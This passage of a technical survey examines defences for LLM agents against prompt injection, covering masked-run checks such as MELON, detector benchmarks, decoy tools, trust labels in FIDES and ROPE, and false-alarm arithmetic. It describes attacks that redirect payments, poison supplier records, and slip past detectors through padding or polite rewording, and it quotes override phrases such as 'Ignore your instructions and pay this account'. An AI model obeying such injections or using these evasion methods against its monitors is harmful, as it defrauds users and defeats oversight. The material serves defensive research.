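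Requiring an exact order can also cause false alarms when the order doesn't matter. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a clinic's agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then recommends departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might recommend orthopaedics before psychiatry, or the reverse. Their system arranges tools in levels and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable if past runs contain both orders. A run that passes this structural check then goes through a semantic check, which would flag an agent that recommends the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain. The system reached an F1 of 0.93 in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in a procurement scenario, where 1 is perfect.

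Similar agents can supply a baseline while an agent has little history of its own. A common statistical method treats the similar agents' rate as if it came from m extra observations of the new agent:

probability = (own count + m × similar agents' rate) / (own total + m)

Suppose assistants at comparable offices share externally after 2% of the emails they read, and m is 100. If a new assistant has read 20 emails and shared nothing, its first external share has a probability of 2/120 and scores 5.9 bits. If it has read 1,000 emails and shared nothing, the probability is 2/1,100 and the score is 9.1 bits. The other offices' data affects the score less as the assistant's own record grows.

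A shared baseline works only if the agents are similar. Abaev and colleagues generate separate policies for different agents, even when the agents use the same tool. A research assistant uses a file-reading tool to open office documents, while an IT agent may use it to open system configuration files. A shared baseline would make both kinds of file look normal for both agents.

### The user's request as a baseline

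A baseline built from the current request needs no record of past behaviour. If the user asks the assistant to share the March accounts with the auditor and it shares the payroll instead, the file doesn't match the request, even though sharing was the right action. A user's first external share raises no alarm if they asked for it.

*AgentTracer* (2026) makes this comparison along three dimensions: the action, its target, and any constraints on it. The system starts from a known event, such as a deleted file, finds the nearest earlier user request in the log, and traces the calls in between to locate where the agent left the task. Because it runs after the incident, it helps investigators but cannot prevent the deletion. Meta's AlignmentCheck makes a similar comparison while the agent is running, checking whether each action serves the request. Both systems have little to compare against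 when the request is vague.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, avoid having to write down a plan. They reason that an agent doing its proper work chooses its next call because of what the user asked. A hijacked agent chooses it because of something in a tool output, so it would probably make the same call if the user's request were absent. In symbols, after a successful attack,

P(next action | request, history, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs)

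MELON tests this at each step, after the agent has proposed a call and before the call runs:

1. It runs the model a second time with the tool outputs but without the user's request. A neutral prompt takes the request's place and asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. It stores every tool call from this masked run. The masked run may follow an injection several steps before the real one does, because it has no user task to finish first.
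3. It turns the real run's proposed call and each stored call into short descriptions, and measures how similar they are in meaning. For an email, it compares the recipient and ignores the body.
4. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent.

A tool call that appears only in the masked run doesn't trigger an alarm. Many injections would sway the agent in the masked run but not in the real one, and stopping the agent for those would interrupt harmless work.

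On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate across four attack styles from 16.06% to 0.24%. Clean utility fell from 80.41% (78 of 97 tasks completed) to 68.04% (66 tasks). Against the strongest attack, the success rate stayed at about 1% as the similarity threshold varied between 0.5 and 0.9.

MELON raised a false alarm on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks (9.28%), compared with 62% for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to find instructions and follow them, for example by completing a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably consider these requests real security risks, since nobody had checked the instructions. But the office assistant's job is mostly to act on what arrives by email, so MELON's false-alarm rate there could be much higher than on AgentDojo.

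Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past the detector on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call. For example, the agent's reply could persuade the user to buy something expensive. In another ten, the real run reused information it already had, while the masked run made a call to fetch it, so the calls didn't match. The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it can happen in parallel and adds little delay.

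### How detectors perform on hijacked runs

Detectors of this kind often get excellent scores. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined how far to trust those scores by reviewing eleven evaluations of detectors that score an agent's recorded actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in each evaluation, and about half in the *TraceAegis* test. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on a second benchmark.

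They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, and no two domains share a tool. It has 5,536 attacked runs, 4,000 ordinary harmless runs, 1,500 harmless runs designed to be hard to classify, and 1,500 failed attacks. They also used AgentDojo's recorded runs of five models without defences, with 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless runs, and scored 4,987 failed attacks separately.

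The simplest detector used ten features of a run, such as its length, the variety of tools and the average length of tool outputs. A second added how often each tool was used. A third, a small recurrent network (GRU), took the sequence of tools along with the ten features. A fourth used all the text of the run, including the injection. All four learned from labelled attacks, so they are classifiers of behaviour rather than pure anomaly detectors, but they rely on much the same evidence as anomaly detectors do. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck with its own decision rule and two models as the judge.

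The table gives results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for a workload in which 2% of runs are attacked. The last column shows how well the same detectors ranked AgentDojo runs, which none of them had trained on.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacked | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.482 |
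| Features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.513 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.934 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the detector would flag about 15 of the 20 attacks in a set of 1,000 runs, along with 188 harmless runs, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of difficult ones, so at the same attack rate its precision could range from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless runs. An operator whose users often make unusual requests should expect precision nearer the bottom of that range.

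No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance. One that compares the meaning of each step scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks in AgentDojo can be learned. The text detector's near-perfect score seems to come from quirks in how the benchmarks were made. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless run.

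AlignmentCheck did transfer, perhaps because it judges whether an action serves the user's request instead of relying on the patterns of one dataset. But Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate how well it transfers. Most of its alarms would also still be false at a 2% attack rate on AgentDojo, where precision would be 9.6% with Llama as the judge and about 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

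The detectors also did worse on unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in AgentDrift at test time, the GRU's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 that the ten features achieved alone. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The detector with tool counts lost its advantage over the ten features when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. The GRU had an input for unknown tools, but it never appeared in training and happened to push scores toward "attack". Replacing 20% of the tool names with that input during training largely fixed the problem, and the false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, even with every name hidden.

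The ten features relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can increase by padding the injection. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected output reduced recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68.2% to zero for the GRU. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the padded injections would still hijack an agent.

All of these detectors scored finished runs, so their recall measures how many hijacked runs an audit would find. A policy engine deciding about a payment halfway through a run has less evidence.

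### New agents, changing work and attacks in the baseline

Cold start, the period before an agent has enough history, can make a baseline either too strict or too loose. A graph of permitted sequences built from a few runs is too strict because it leaves out most legitimate sequences. But when Abaev and colleagues learned input patterns from ten runs, the patterns were so loose that they matched any text. With 60 runs, the patterns became restrictive enough to be useful. While the history builds up, an operator can use a request-based check and send high-stakes calls to a person.

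Legitimate behaviour also changes. If the firm adopts a new file-sharing service, every share goes through a tool with no history, the situation that raised the GRU's false-positive rate to 73.7%. Replacing the agent's model can have a similar effect. When Abaev and colleagues switched from GPT-4.1 to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, harmless runs that failed because of the model's own errors rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for the IT agent. A baseline recorded with one model may therefore describe the next one poorly. The detector that compares the meaning of steps performed better in new domains, with an AUROC of at least 0.904, but at its old threshold its recall in banking fell to 34.5%. The operator has to recheck the threshold on current work even if the AUROC remains high.

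Updating the baseline regularly keeps it current but can also cause attacks to be counted as normal behaviour. In the running example, an external share followed one of 500 mail-readings and scored 9.0 bits. If ten successful attacks go unnoticed and enter the records, the count becomes 11 in 510 and the next malicious share scores only 5.5 bits.

Abaev and colleagues assume that no attacks occur during staging, and suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Leaving them out also excludes rare legitimate work, which causes more false alarms later. In *TraceAegis*, new runs can add relationships between tools to the baseline but never remove them, so a sequence learned from an attack would stay permitted until someone rebuilt the baseline without it. Waiting before adding new sessions to the baseline gives staff time to discover attacks, but it also prolongs false alarms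 after a legitimate change.

### Decoy tools

A decoy tool is one that none of an agent's legitimate tasks require. It gives the operator a behavioural signal without needing a record of normal use. The idea comes from honeypots, which are systems set up as traps for intruders. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that a honeypot has no production purpose, so any contact with it is suspicious.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three decoy tools to an agent's list, with names like "export_all_user_data" and "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". These tools only return an error. The system also plants five fake credentials, such as an admin password, and watches for them in the arguments of outgoing calls. Alongside these decoys, it applies a fixed rule that checks accounts, email domains and web addresses against lists of approved values.

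To measure false alarms, Rassul and Rashid ran AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini. None of the 485 runs set off an alarm, which puts the true rate below 0.79% with 95% confidence if the runs are independent. But five attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other. If the repeats added no information, the evidence would amount to 97 runs and the upper limit would be about 3.8%. For the office assistant's 200 tasks a day, those limits correspond to 1.6 and 7.6 false alarms a day, and the actual number could be zero.

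*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for a similar decoy detector, on the grounds that no harmless request leads to the fake tools. But an agent could still choose a decoy by mistake. In the *AgentGuardian* test, GPT-4.1 sometimes proposed irrelevant tools during harmless IT tasks. Giving decoys blatantly malicious names makes such mistakes less likely, but it may also deter a hijacked agent from using them.

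The decoys fired less often than the lists of approved values. In 512 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools fired 15 times and the lists 120 times. With GPT-5-mini, the counts were 59 and 127, and with Llama 3.3 70B, no attack triggered a fake tool. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to browse the files that held them.

Rassul and Rashid report that the whole system caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. Elsewhere they report an attack success rate of zero for GPT-5-mini, so "followed" presumably includes runs in which the agent started on the attacker's instructions without achieving the goal. They also wrote 48 attacks that assume varying levels of knowledge of the defence. These attacks succeeded in 84 runs, and the system detected 77 of them.

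Operators can also use calls to decoy tools as labels, because each call supplies a confirmed example of a hijacked run, which they rarely have. Rassul and Rashid trained a classifier on such runs using 30 features of the agent's behaviour, and it reached an F1 of 0.990 on models it hadn't seen. That score covers only attacks that trigger a decoy. An injection that makes the assistant email confidential figures to an approved contact with the ordinary mail tool triggers no decoy, so it would also be missing from the training data.

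## Labelling data by the trust in its source

A politely worded injection that leads to an ordinary tool call can get past both a classifier and an anomaly score. But the agent's software can often identify where the instruction came from. It can attach a source-trust label to data on entry and carry that label along as the agent works. The policy engine then checks the label when the agent requests a tool call.

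### From an email to a payment

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how much its source is trusted. Each tool labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field, so an email's body can have a different label from its date. The developer's rules and the user's request normally count as trusted. The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted, and a finer one lists everyone who could have written the data.

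When the agent combines data, the result takes the lowest trust among its inputs:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

Processing data cannot raise its trust level. In *SPA* (2026), a related system, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. If the agent takes a step only because of something in an email, that step also carries the email's label, even if the call contains none of the email's text.

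Suppose a user tells the office assistant to pay a supplier €1,200, and the assistant finds the account number in the footer of an outside email.

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | User's request | Trusted |
| Amount | User's request | Trusted |
| Account number | Outside email | Untrusted |
| Payment as a whole | All of these | Untrusted |

One FIDES policy allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, so it would block this payment. It would block it even if the footer were genuine, because the label records only that an outsider could have written the number.

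A second kind of label lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES can check that every recipient is on the list. This limits who can receive payroll data, for example, though an injection can still trigger an email.

### When everything becomes untrusted

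The software usually doesn't know where each part of the call came from, although the table assumes it does. The language model reads the request and the email as one text, and nobody can say for certain which parts influenced its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. That makes the amount untrusted too, because the model wrote it into the call after reading the email. Everything the model writes afterwards is also untrusted.

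*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this effect "label explosion", and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's label quickly becomes too restrictive. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), once the program has read a single page from phony.com, any write that requires the user's level of trust fails. If the office assistant read a stranger's email at the start of a task, every later payment and file share would be untrusted.

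FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. If a tool result would lower the trust of the conversation, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, if a user asks the assistant to forward the latest three emails to a colleague, the model can request this without reading them, so the choice of tool and recipient stays trusted. The policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

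Some tasks require reading the hidden text. FIDES can pass it to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. If that model extracts an account number from the email, the number is still untrusted and the payment still fails. The model could instead give a yes or no answer on whether the email's account matches the supplier list. A policy may accept this answer because it carries only one bit of information. An injection could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't supply a new account as long as the assistant takes the number from the list.

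On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection attack when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded against all the designs they compared, so hiding data alone was not enough protection. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. When neither enforced a policy, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because it hides data. Hiding data also helps little with a request such as "deal with the morning's invoices", where the planning model has to read the emails to know what to do.

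*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes text the agent doesn't need. Before each step, a screener estimates which earlier passages matter for the next action. The software computes the label from those passages alone and hides anything less trusted or more confidential than that label allows. If the assistant has read a stranger's email and the user then asks it to add a dentist's appointment to the calendar, the screener can leave the email out, and the calendar entry stays trusted. If the label still breaks the policy for a tool, the system asks the user.

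The screener is either a language model or a small network that reads attention scores, and the network was right 81% of the time on test data. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted passage, the agent may fail the task without it, but the passage can't influence the call. If the screener wrongly includes one, the user gets a needless question. Zhong and colleagues report that the system prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo and reduced the tasks completed under attack by 2%.

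To pay the supplier's invoice, however, the agent needs the email. RTBAS would therefore ask the user to approve the payment, and the protection would depend on whether the user checks the account number.

### ROPE's check on each parameter

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid tracking influence through the model at all. Their system checks whether each important value in a call appears in a source that the user's request makes acceptable. It works as follows:

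1. Before deployment, the developer lists the tools that change something or send data out, along with the parameters an attacker could misuse. For a payment tool, this is the recipient. Each parameter gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request, the list and some facts about the user's account, but no tool outputs. It identifies the senders the user referred to and can change a rule for this task. For example, it can fix the recipient to one account that the user typed.
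3. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each tool output using the platform's own data, such as an email's verified sender. It ignores any claims in the text. A file or web page that can't be traced to a verified author counts as untrusted, even if the user asked for it by name.
4. When the agent requests a call that changes something, the software looks for each listed value in the accepted sources. The value must appear whole, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable.
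5. If any listed value fails, the software blocks the call. Calls that only read data always pass.

The accepted sources are the request itself, messages from verified senders the user named, and protected fields in the user's records, such as past transactions. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice from a particular supplier's address, the check accepts an account number in that supplier's verified email but rejects one that appears only in a stranger's email. The rule tables for the payment tools in the tests list the recipient but not the amount, so an injection that changed only the amount would pass this check.

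Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the request into a program and records the source of every value in it. DRIFT checks calls against a plan inferred from the request, and PFI hides untrusted content from the planning model.

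| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 45.0% | 33.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| MELON | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because the agent completed no tasks and so gave an attacker little to exploit. The result comes from a competing team's test on tasks poorly suited to a fixed program, so it doesn't show how CaMeL performs on more predictable work. PFI's result illustrates a risk of hiding data. In one task, a user asked the agent to email some keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there.

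Across four models, ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2% to 0.3%, and the agents completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence. On AgentDojo, where requests leave less for the agent to find out, the attack success rate was higher, at 3.7% to 4.6%. DRIFT also combined good utility with low attack success on AgentDojo, so ROPE's advantage is mostly in tasks that depend on information the agent discovers as it works.

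Much of the lost utility comes from cases like the supplier's invoice. In one task, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The company's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE treats the bill as text anyone could have written, so it refused the payment. Of 411 attempts at harmless tasks on the two benchmarks, 215 failed, and 96 of those included a refusal by ROPE. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in a source that an attacker could have written to. Another 10 failed because the agent reworded something, such as the title of an event.

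The final check uses no model, but its rules depend on how the router interprets the request. With default rules and no router, GPT-4o-mini completed 25.0% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. A rule that accepted any value found in the environment raised completion to 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. The result in the table used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, which loosened only 2 rules across the 60 tasks. Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding the router to loosen rules brought the attack success rate back to zero, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the three cheaper routers.

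### Rewording an attack does not change its source

An attacker can change a classifier's score by editing the text, but this doesn't change the trust label on its source. "Ignore your instructions and pay this account" and "Our bank details have changed" can get very different injection scores, but they get the same trust label if they come from the same outside address. Making the payment resemble routine work would lower its anomaly score but wouldn't change the label either. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a given value, rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision as long as the platform reports origins correctly. When an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote its injections on AgentDojo, the attack success rate against ROPE rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on any model.

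The proof covers only the check, so a better-worded attack can still persuade the agent to attempt a different call, or to choose the wrong account when two appear in accepted sources. It can also do harm through text that has no single correct source. Across both benchmarks, 51 of 3,407 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and needed no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a destination that passed the check. For example, one user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from it. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to a source that the attacker could write to.

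CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE use labels as strict rules, so a source either may or may not supply a value, however harmless the text looks. A graded system scores the source and weighs that score with other evidence, as SIEVE does with its provenance weight. Grading can make distinctions that two levels can't. For example, a firm has good reason to treat a supplier with ten years of correct invoices differently from a sender who first wrote this morning, though both are outsiders.

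The drawback is that a weighted sum can make wording matter again. Suppose a policy computes

risk = 0.5 × distrust of source + 0.5 × injection score

and blocks anything above 0.6. An unknown sender has a distrust of 0.9. A crude injection that also scores 0.9 gives a risk of 0.9, and the policy blocks it. If the attacker rewrites it politely and the injection score falls to 0.1, the risk is 0.5 and the call goes through, although the source is the same. Taking the strictest result of several separate rules, as the policy gate in LivePI does, avoids this problem.

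Averaging trust over the inputs causes a similar problem. If nine of the firm's own documents each have a trust of 1 and an attacker's email has a trust of 0.1, the email lowers the average only to 0.91, whereas the minimum would be 0.1.

Someone also has to choose these numbers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a different kind of graded label, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each of its sources. This could reduce label explosion, but it is still a research direction and hasn't been tested as a defence.

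### Wrong labels and altered content

All of these systems depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters. In LivePI's group chats, strangers' messages wrongly carried the user's role, and all 15 attacks succeeded against every model. Zhao and colleagues identify the wrong role as one of the main causes. The attackers posted plain requests that mentioned the agent, from accounts that couldn't message it privately. Emails reached the model marked as tool results, and email attacks succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, even though they used ten kinds of deceptive framing.

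If the software treats a stranger's message as the user's request, FIDES labels its contents as trusted, and a strict policy would not correct the mistake. ROPE's router would write a policy to fit the stranger's message, and the attacker's account number would pass because it appears in the supposed request. A labelling error lets through everything that arrives by that route until somebody fixes it, whereas a classifier that misses one attack may catch the next, because its misses depend on the text. The software therefore has to take each sender's identity from the chat platform and attach it to the message before adding the message to the conversation.

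Where data is stored can also be a poor guide to who wrote it. Zhao and colleagues put injections in a to-do list on the agent's own machine, which an attacker could do through a shared folder. The success rate ranged from zero with Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% with GLM-5. A rule that trusts all local files would label this list as safe. The user's own records can have the same problem. In an order history, the platform generates the order numbers but sellers write the product descriptions, so ROPE labels the fields separately and trusts none of them if it can't tell them apart.

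A correct label can also lead to a wrong decision if an attacker takes over a trusted source. If someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends new bank details, the sender's address is real and passes verification. ROPE assumes that the named sender wrote the message, so it would accept the new account if the user had named that supplier. A stricter rule for payments could accept only accounts that the user typed or has paid before. This would stop the fraud, but the user would have to help with every genuine change of bank details.

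Finally, an agent can turn untrusted data into trusted data by saving it. An injected email might ask the office assistant to update a supplier's account number in the firm's supplier list. The next day, the assistant reads the list as a trusted record and pays the attacker. Zhong and colleagues describe the same weakness with confidential data, where one tool sends a private message and another later returns it labelled as public. To prevent this, ROPE checks the write as well as the payment. A value can enter a record only under a rule at least as strict as the rule for any call that will later use it, so the assistant couldn't add the attacker's account to the list.

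## Counting false alarms and what they cost

It creates some work for the firm when a trust label blocks a supplier's genuine account number, or when a classifier or anomaly score flags a harmless email. The number of such mistakes depends mostly on how much harmless material the detector processes. For the office assistant, 1,998 of every 2,000 tool outputs are harmless.

### Precision when attacks are rare

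Suppose an operator scans N tool outputs, and a share b of them contain an injection. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f raises N × b × r true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Stefan Axelsson used in 2000 to support his warning about intrusion detectors. When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too.

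For the office assistant, b is one in a thousand. The table assumes a recall of 60% and compares two false-positive rates. That recall is realistic, since Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured 61% for the small version of Prompt Guard 2 on two agent benchmarks, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
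| False alarms a day | 20 | 2 |
| True alarms a day | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Precision | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| Tasks with at least one false alarm | 9.6% | 1.0% |

The formula is easier to reason with as a ratio:

true alarms per false alarm = (r / f) × b / (1 − b)

At a 1% false-positive rate, r / f is 60 and b / (1 − b) is 1/999, which gives about 17 false alarms for each true one. Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught every attack at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be true at 60% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.06%.

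Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, made the same calculation for detectors they had trained. Their best one, a DeBERTa encoder, reached an F1 of 0.988 on a test set in which just over half of the prompts were attacks. If the detector stayed the same but only one prompt in ten were an attack, its precision would be 0.893. With one in a thousand, it would be 0.070, so about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. The precision of a smaller encoder, DistilBERT, would fall from 0.813 to 0.038 over the same change. Rare attacks also lower the precision of detectors of behaviour, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they assumed that 2% of runs were attacked.

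An operator rarely knows the base rate, because nobody counts the attacks that every check missed. If the office received one injection in ten thousand outputs instead of one in a thousand, precision at a 1% false-positive rate would drop from 5.7% to 0.6%, but false alarms would stay at 20 a day. An operator can therefore forecast the workload from harmless traffic alone, but has to guess how common attacks are to forecast precision.

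### False alarms per task

Each of the office assistant's tasks involves ten outputs, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt the task, which users notice. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 1 − (1 − f)^10, where f is the false-positive rate per output, as with the pieces of a long document. At a 1% false-positive rate, 9.6% of tasks have at least one false alarm, or about 19 of the day's 200, and at 0.1% the share falls to 1.0%.

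In practice, a detector's errors are correlated, because it gives the same text the same score every time and the outputs of one tool share most of their text. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password, and the tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard, an encoder built to detect injections, gives this record a score of 1.00. With that detector, every password change would raise an alarm, even on a retry.

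The office assistant's 20 false alarms average one for every ten tasks however they are distributed, but clustering changes who is affected. If a detector flagged all ten outputs in each of two long tasks, the other 198 tasks would have no false alarms. If it flagged every confirmation from the payment tool, staff who pay invoices would get an alarm each time, while those who only manage calendars would never get one. The overall false-positive rate could be 1% in both cases.

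Liu measured false alarms on the kind of text that agents read. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack, so every flag on the outputs was a false alarm. The calls produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 tasks in τ-bench. Liu ran fifteen detectors on these outputs at their default thresholds and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors.

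| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
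| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

In the first two rows, Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks far fewer tasks, because its false alarms cluster more in the same tasks. An operator therefore can't work out the share of blocked tasks from the share of flagged outputs alone and has to count both.

Detectors that over-flagged on one of these benchmarks usually over-flagged on the other (rank correlation 0.67), though Prismor and Prompt Guard 1 are clear exceptions. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool outputs in the two benchmarks.

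The difference comes largely from format. AgentDojo's tools return records in YAML, a plain-text format that puts a field name, or key, before each value, as in "subject: Invoice 114". On a related set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the keys cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and changed its recall by only about one percentage point. Sheltron accepts a marker that specifies the type of input text. Marking the text as a tool result instead of "other" lowered its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

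Such changes take almost no effort, so they are worth trying, but they don't make a poor detector good. With the keys removed and the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections. Format had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, which blocked almost no tasks in Liu's test but flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless long documents in *LongPIBench*.

Recall carries over from one kind of text to another even less reliably than false-alarm rates do. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At 2.1% recall, the office assistant would raise 20 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every 24 days. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which probably explains the high score. The data also contains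 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was different.

Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, at 82.2% and 100%. Even a detector that raises no false alarms on 339 harmless outputs could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence, or as many as 18 false alarms a day in the office. If a detector flags none of the 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, the limit falls to 0.2%, or 4 a day. Because the outputs are clustered, the evidence is weaker than these limits imply.

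Both benchmarks simulate their tools, and Liu expects the absolute rates to differ on real web pages and documents. An operator can repeat the test by running a detector on a few weeks of the office's own tool outputs that staff believe to be harmless, then sorting the flags by tool. If most flags come from one confirmation message that contains no outside text, the operator can stop scanning that message at little risk. A calendar entry or a payment reference needs more care, because an outsider may have written part of it.

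### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some false alarms come from wording rather than format. A detector that has learned to associate words like "ignore" and "instructions" with attacks may flag a colleague's note that says "Ignore my earlier instructions, the meeting is at three". This error, called over-defence, affects people who write about attacks every day, such as the firm's security staff, far more than others.

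NotInject is a test set of harmless prompts that contain varying numbers of such trigger words. Li and colleagues, who developed it, attributed over-defence to detectors relying on single words, and trained PIGuard not to do so. PIGuard's 29.5% false-positive rate on AgentDojo's outputs suggests that this kind of training does not protect against false alarms caused by format.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on guard models, which look for harmful content in general. Three of these, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged more of the harmless prompts as the number of trigger words rose. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. It works by hiding some of the words in a text and measuring how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe:

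score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means the "unsafe" label fits the text better. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so one alarming word should have less influence than in a model that predicts the label directly.

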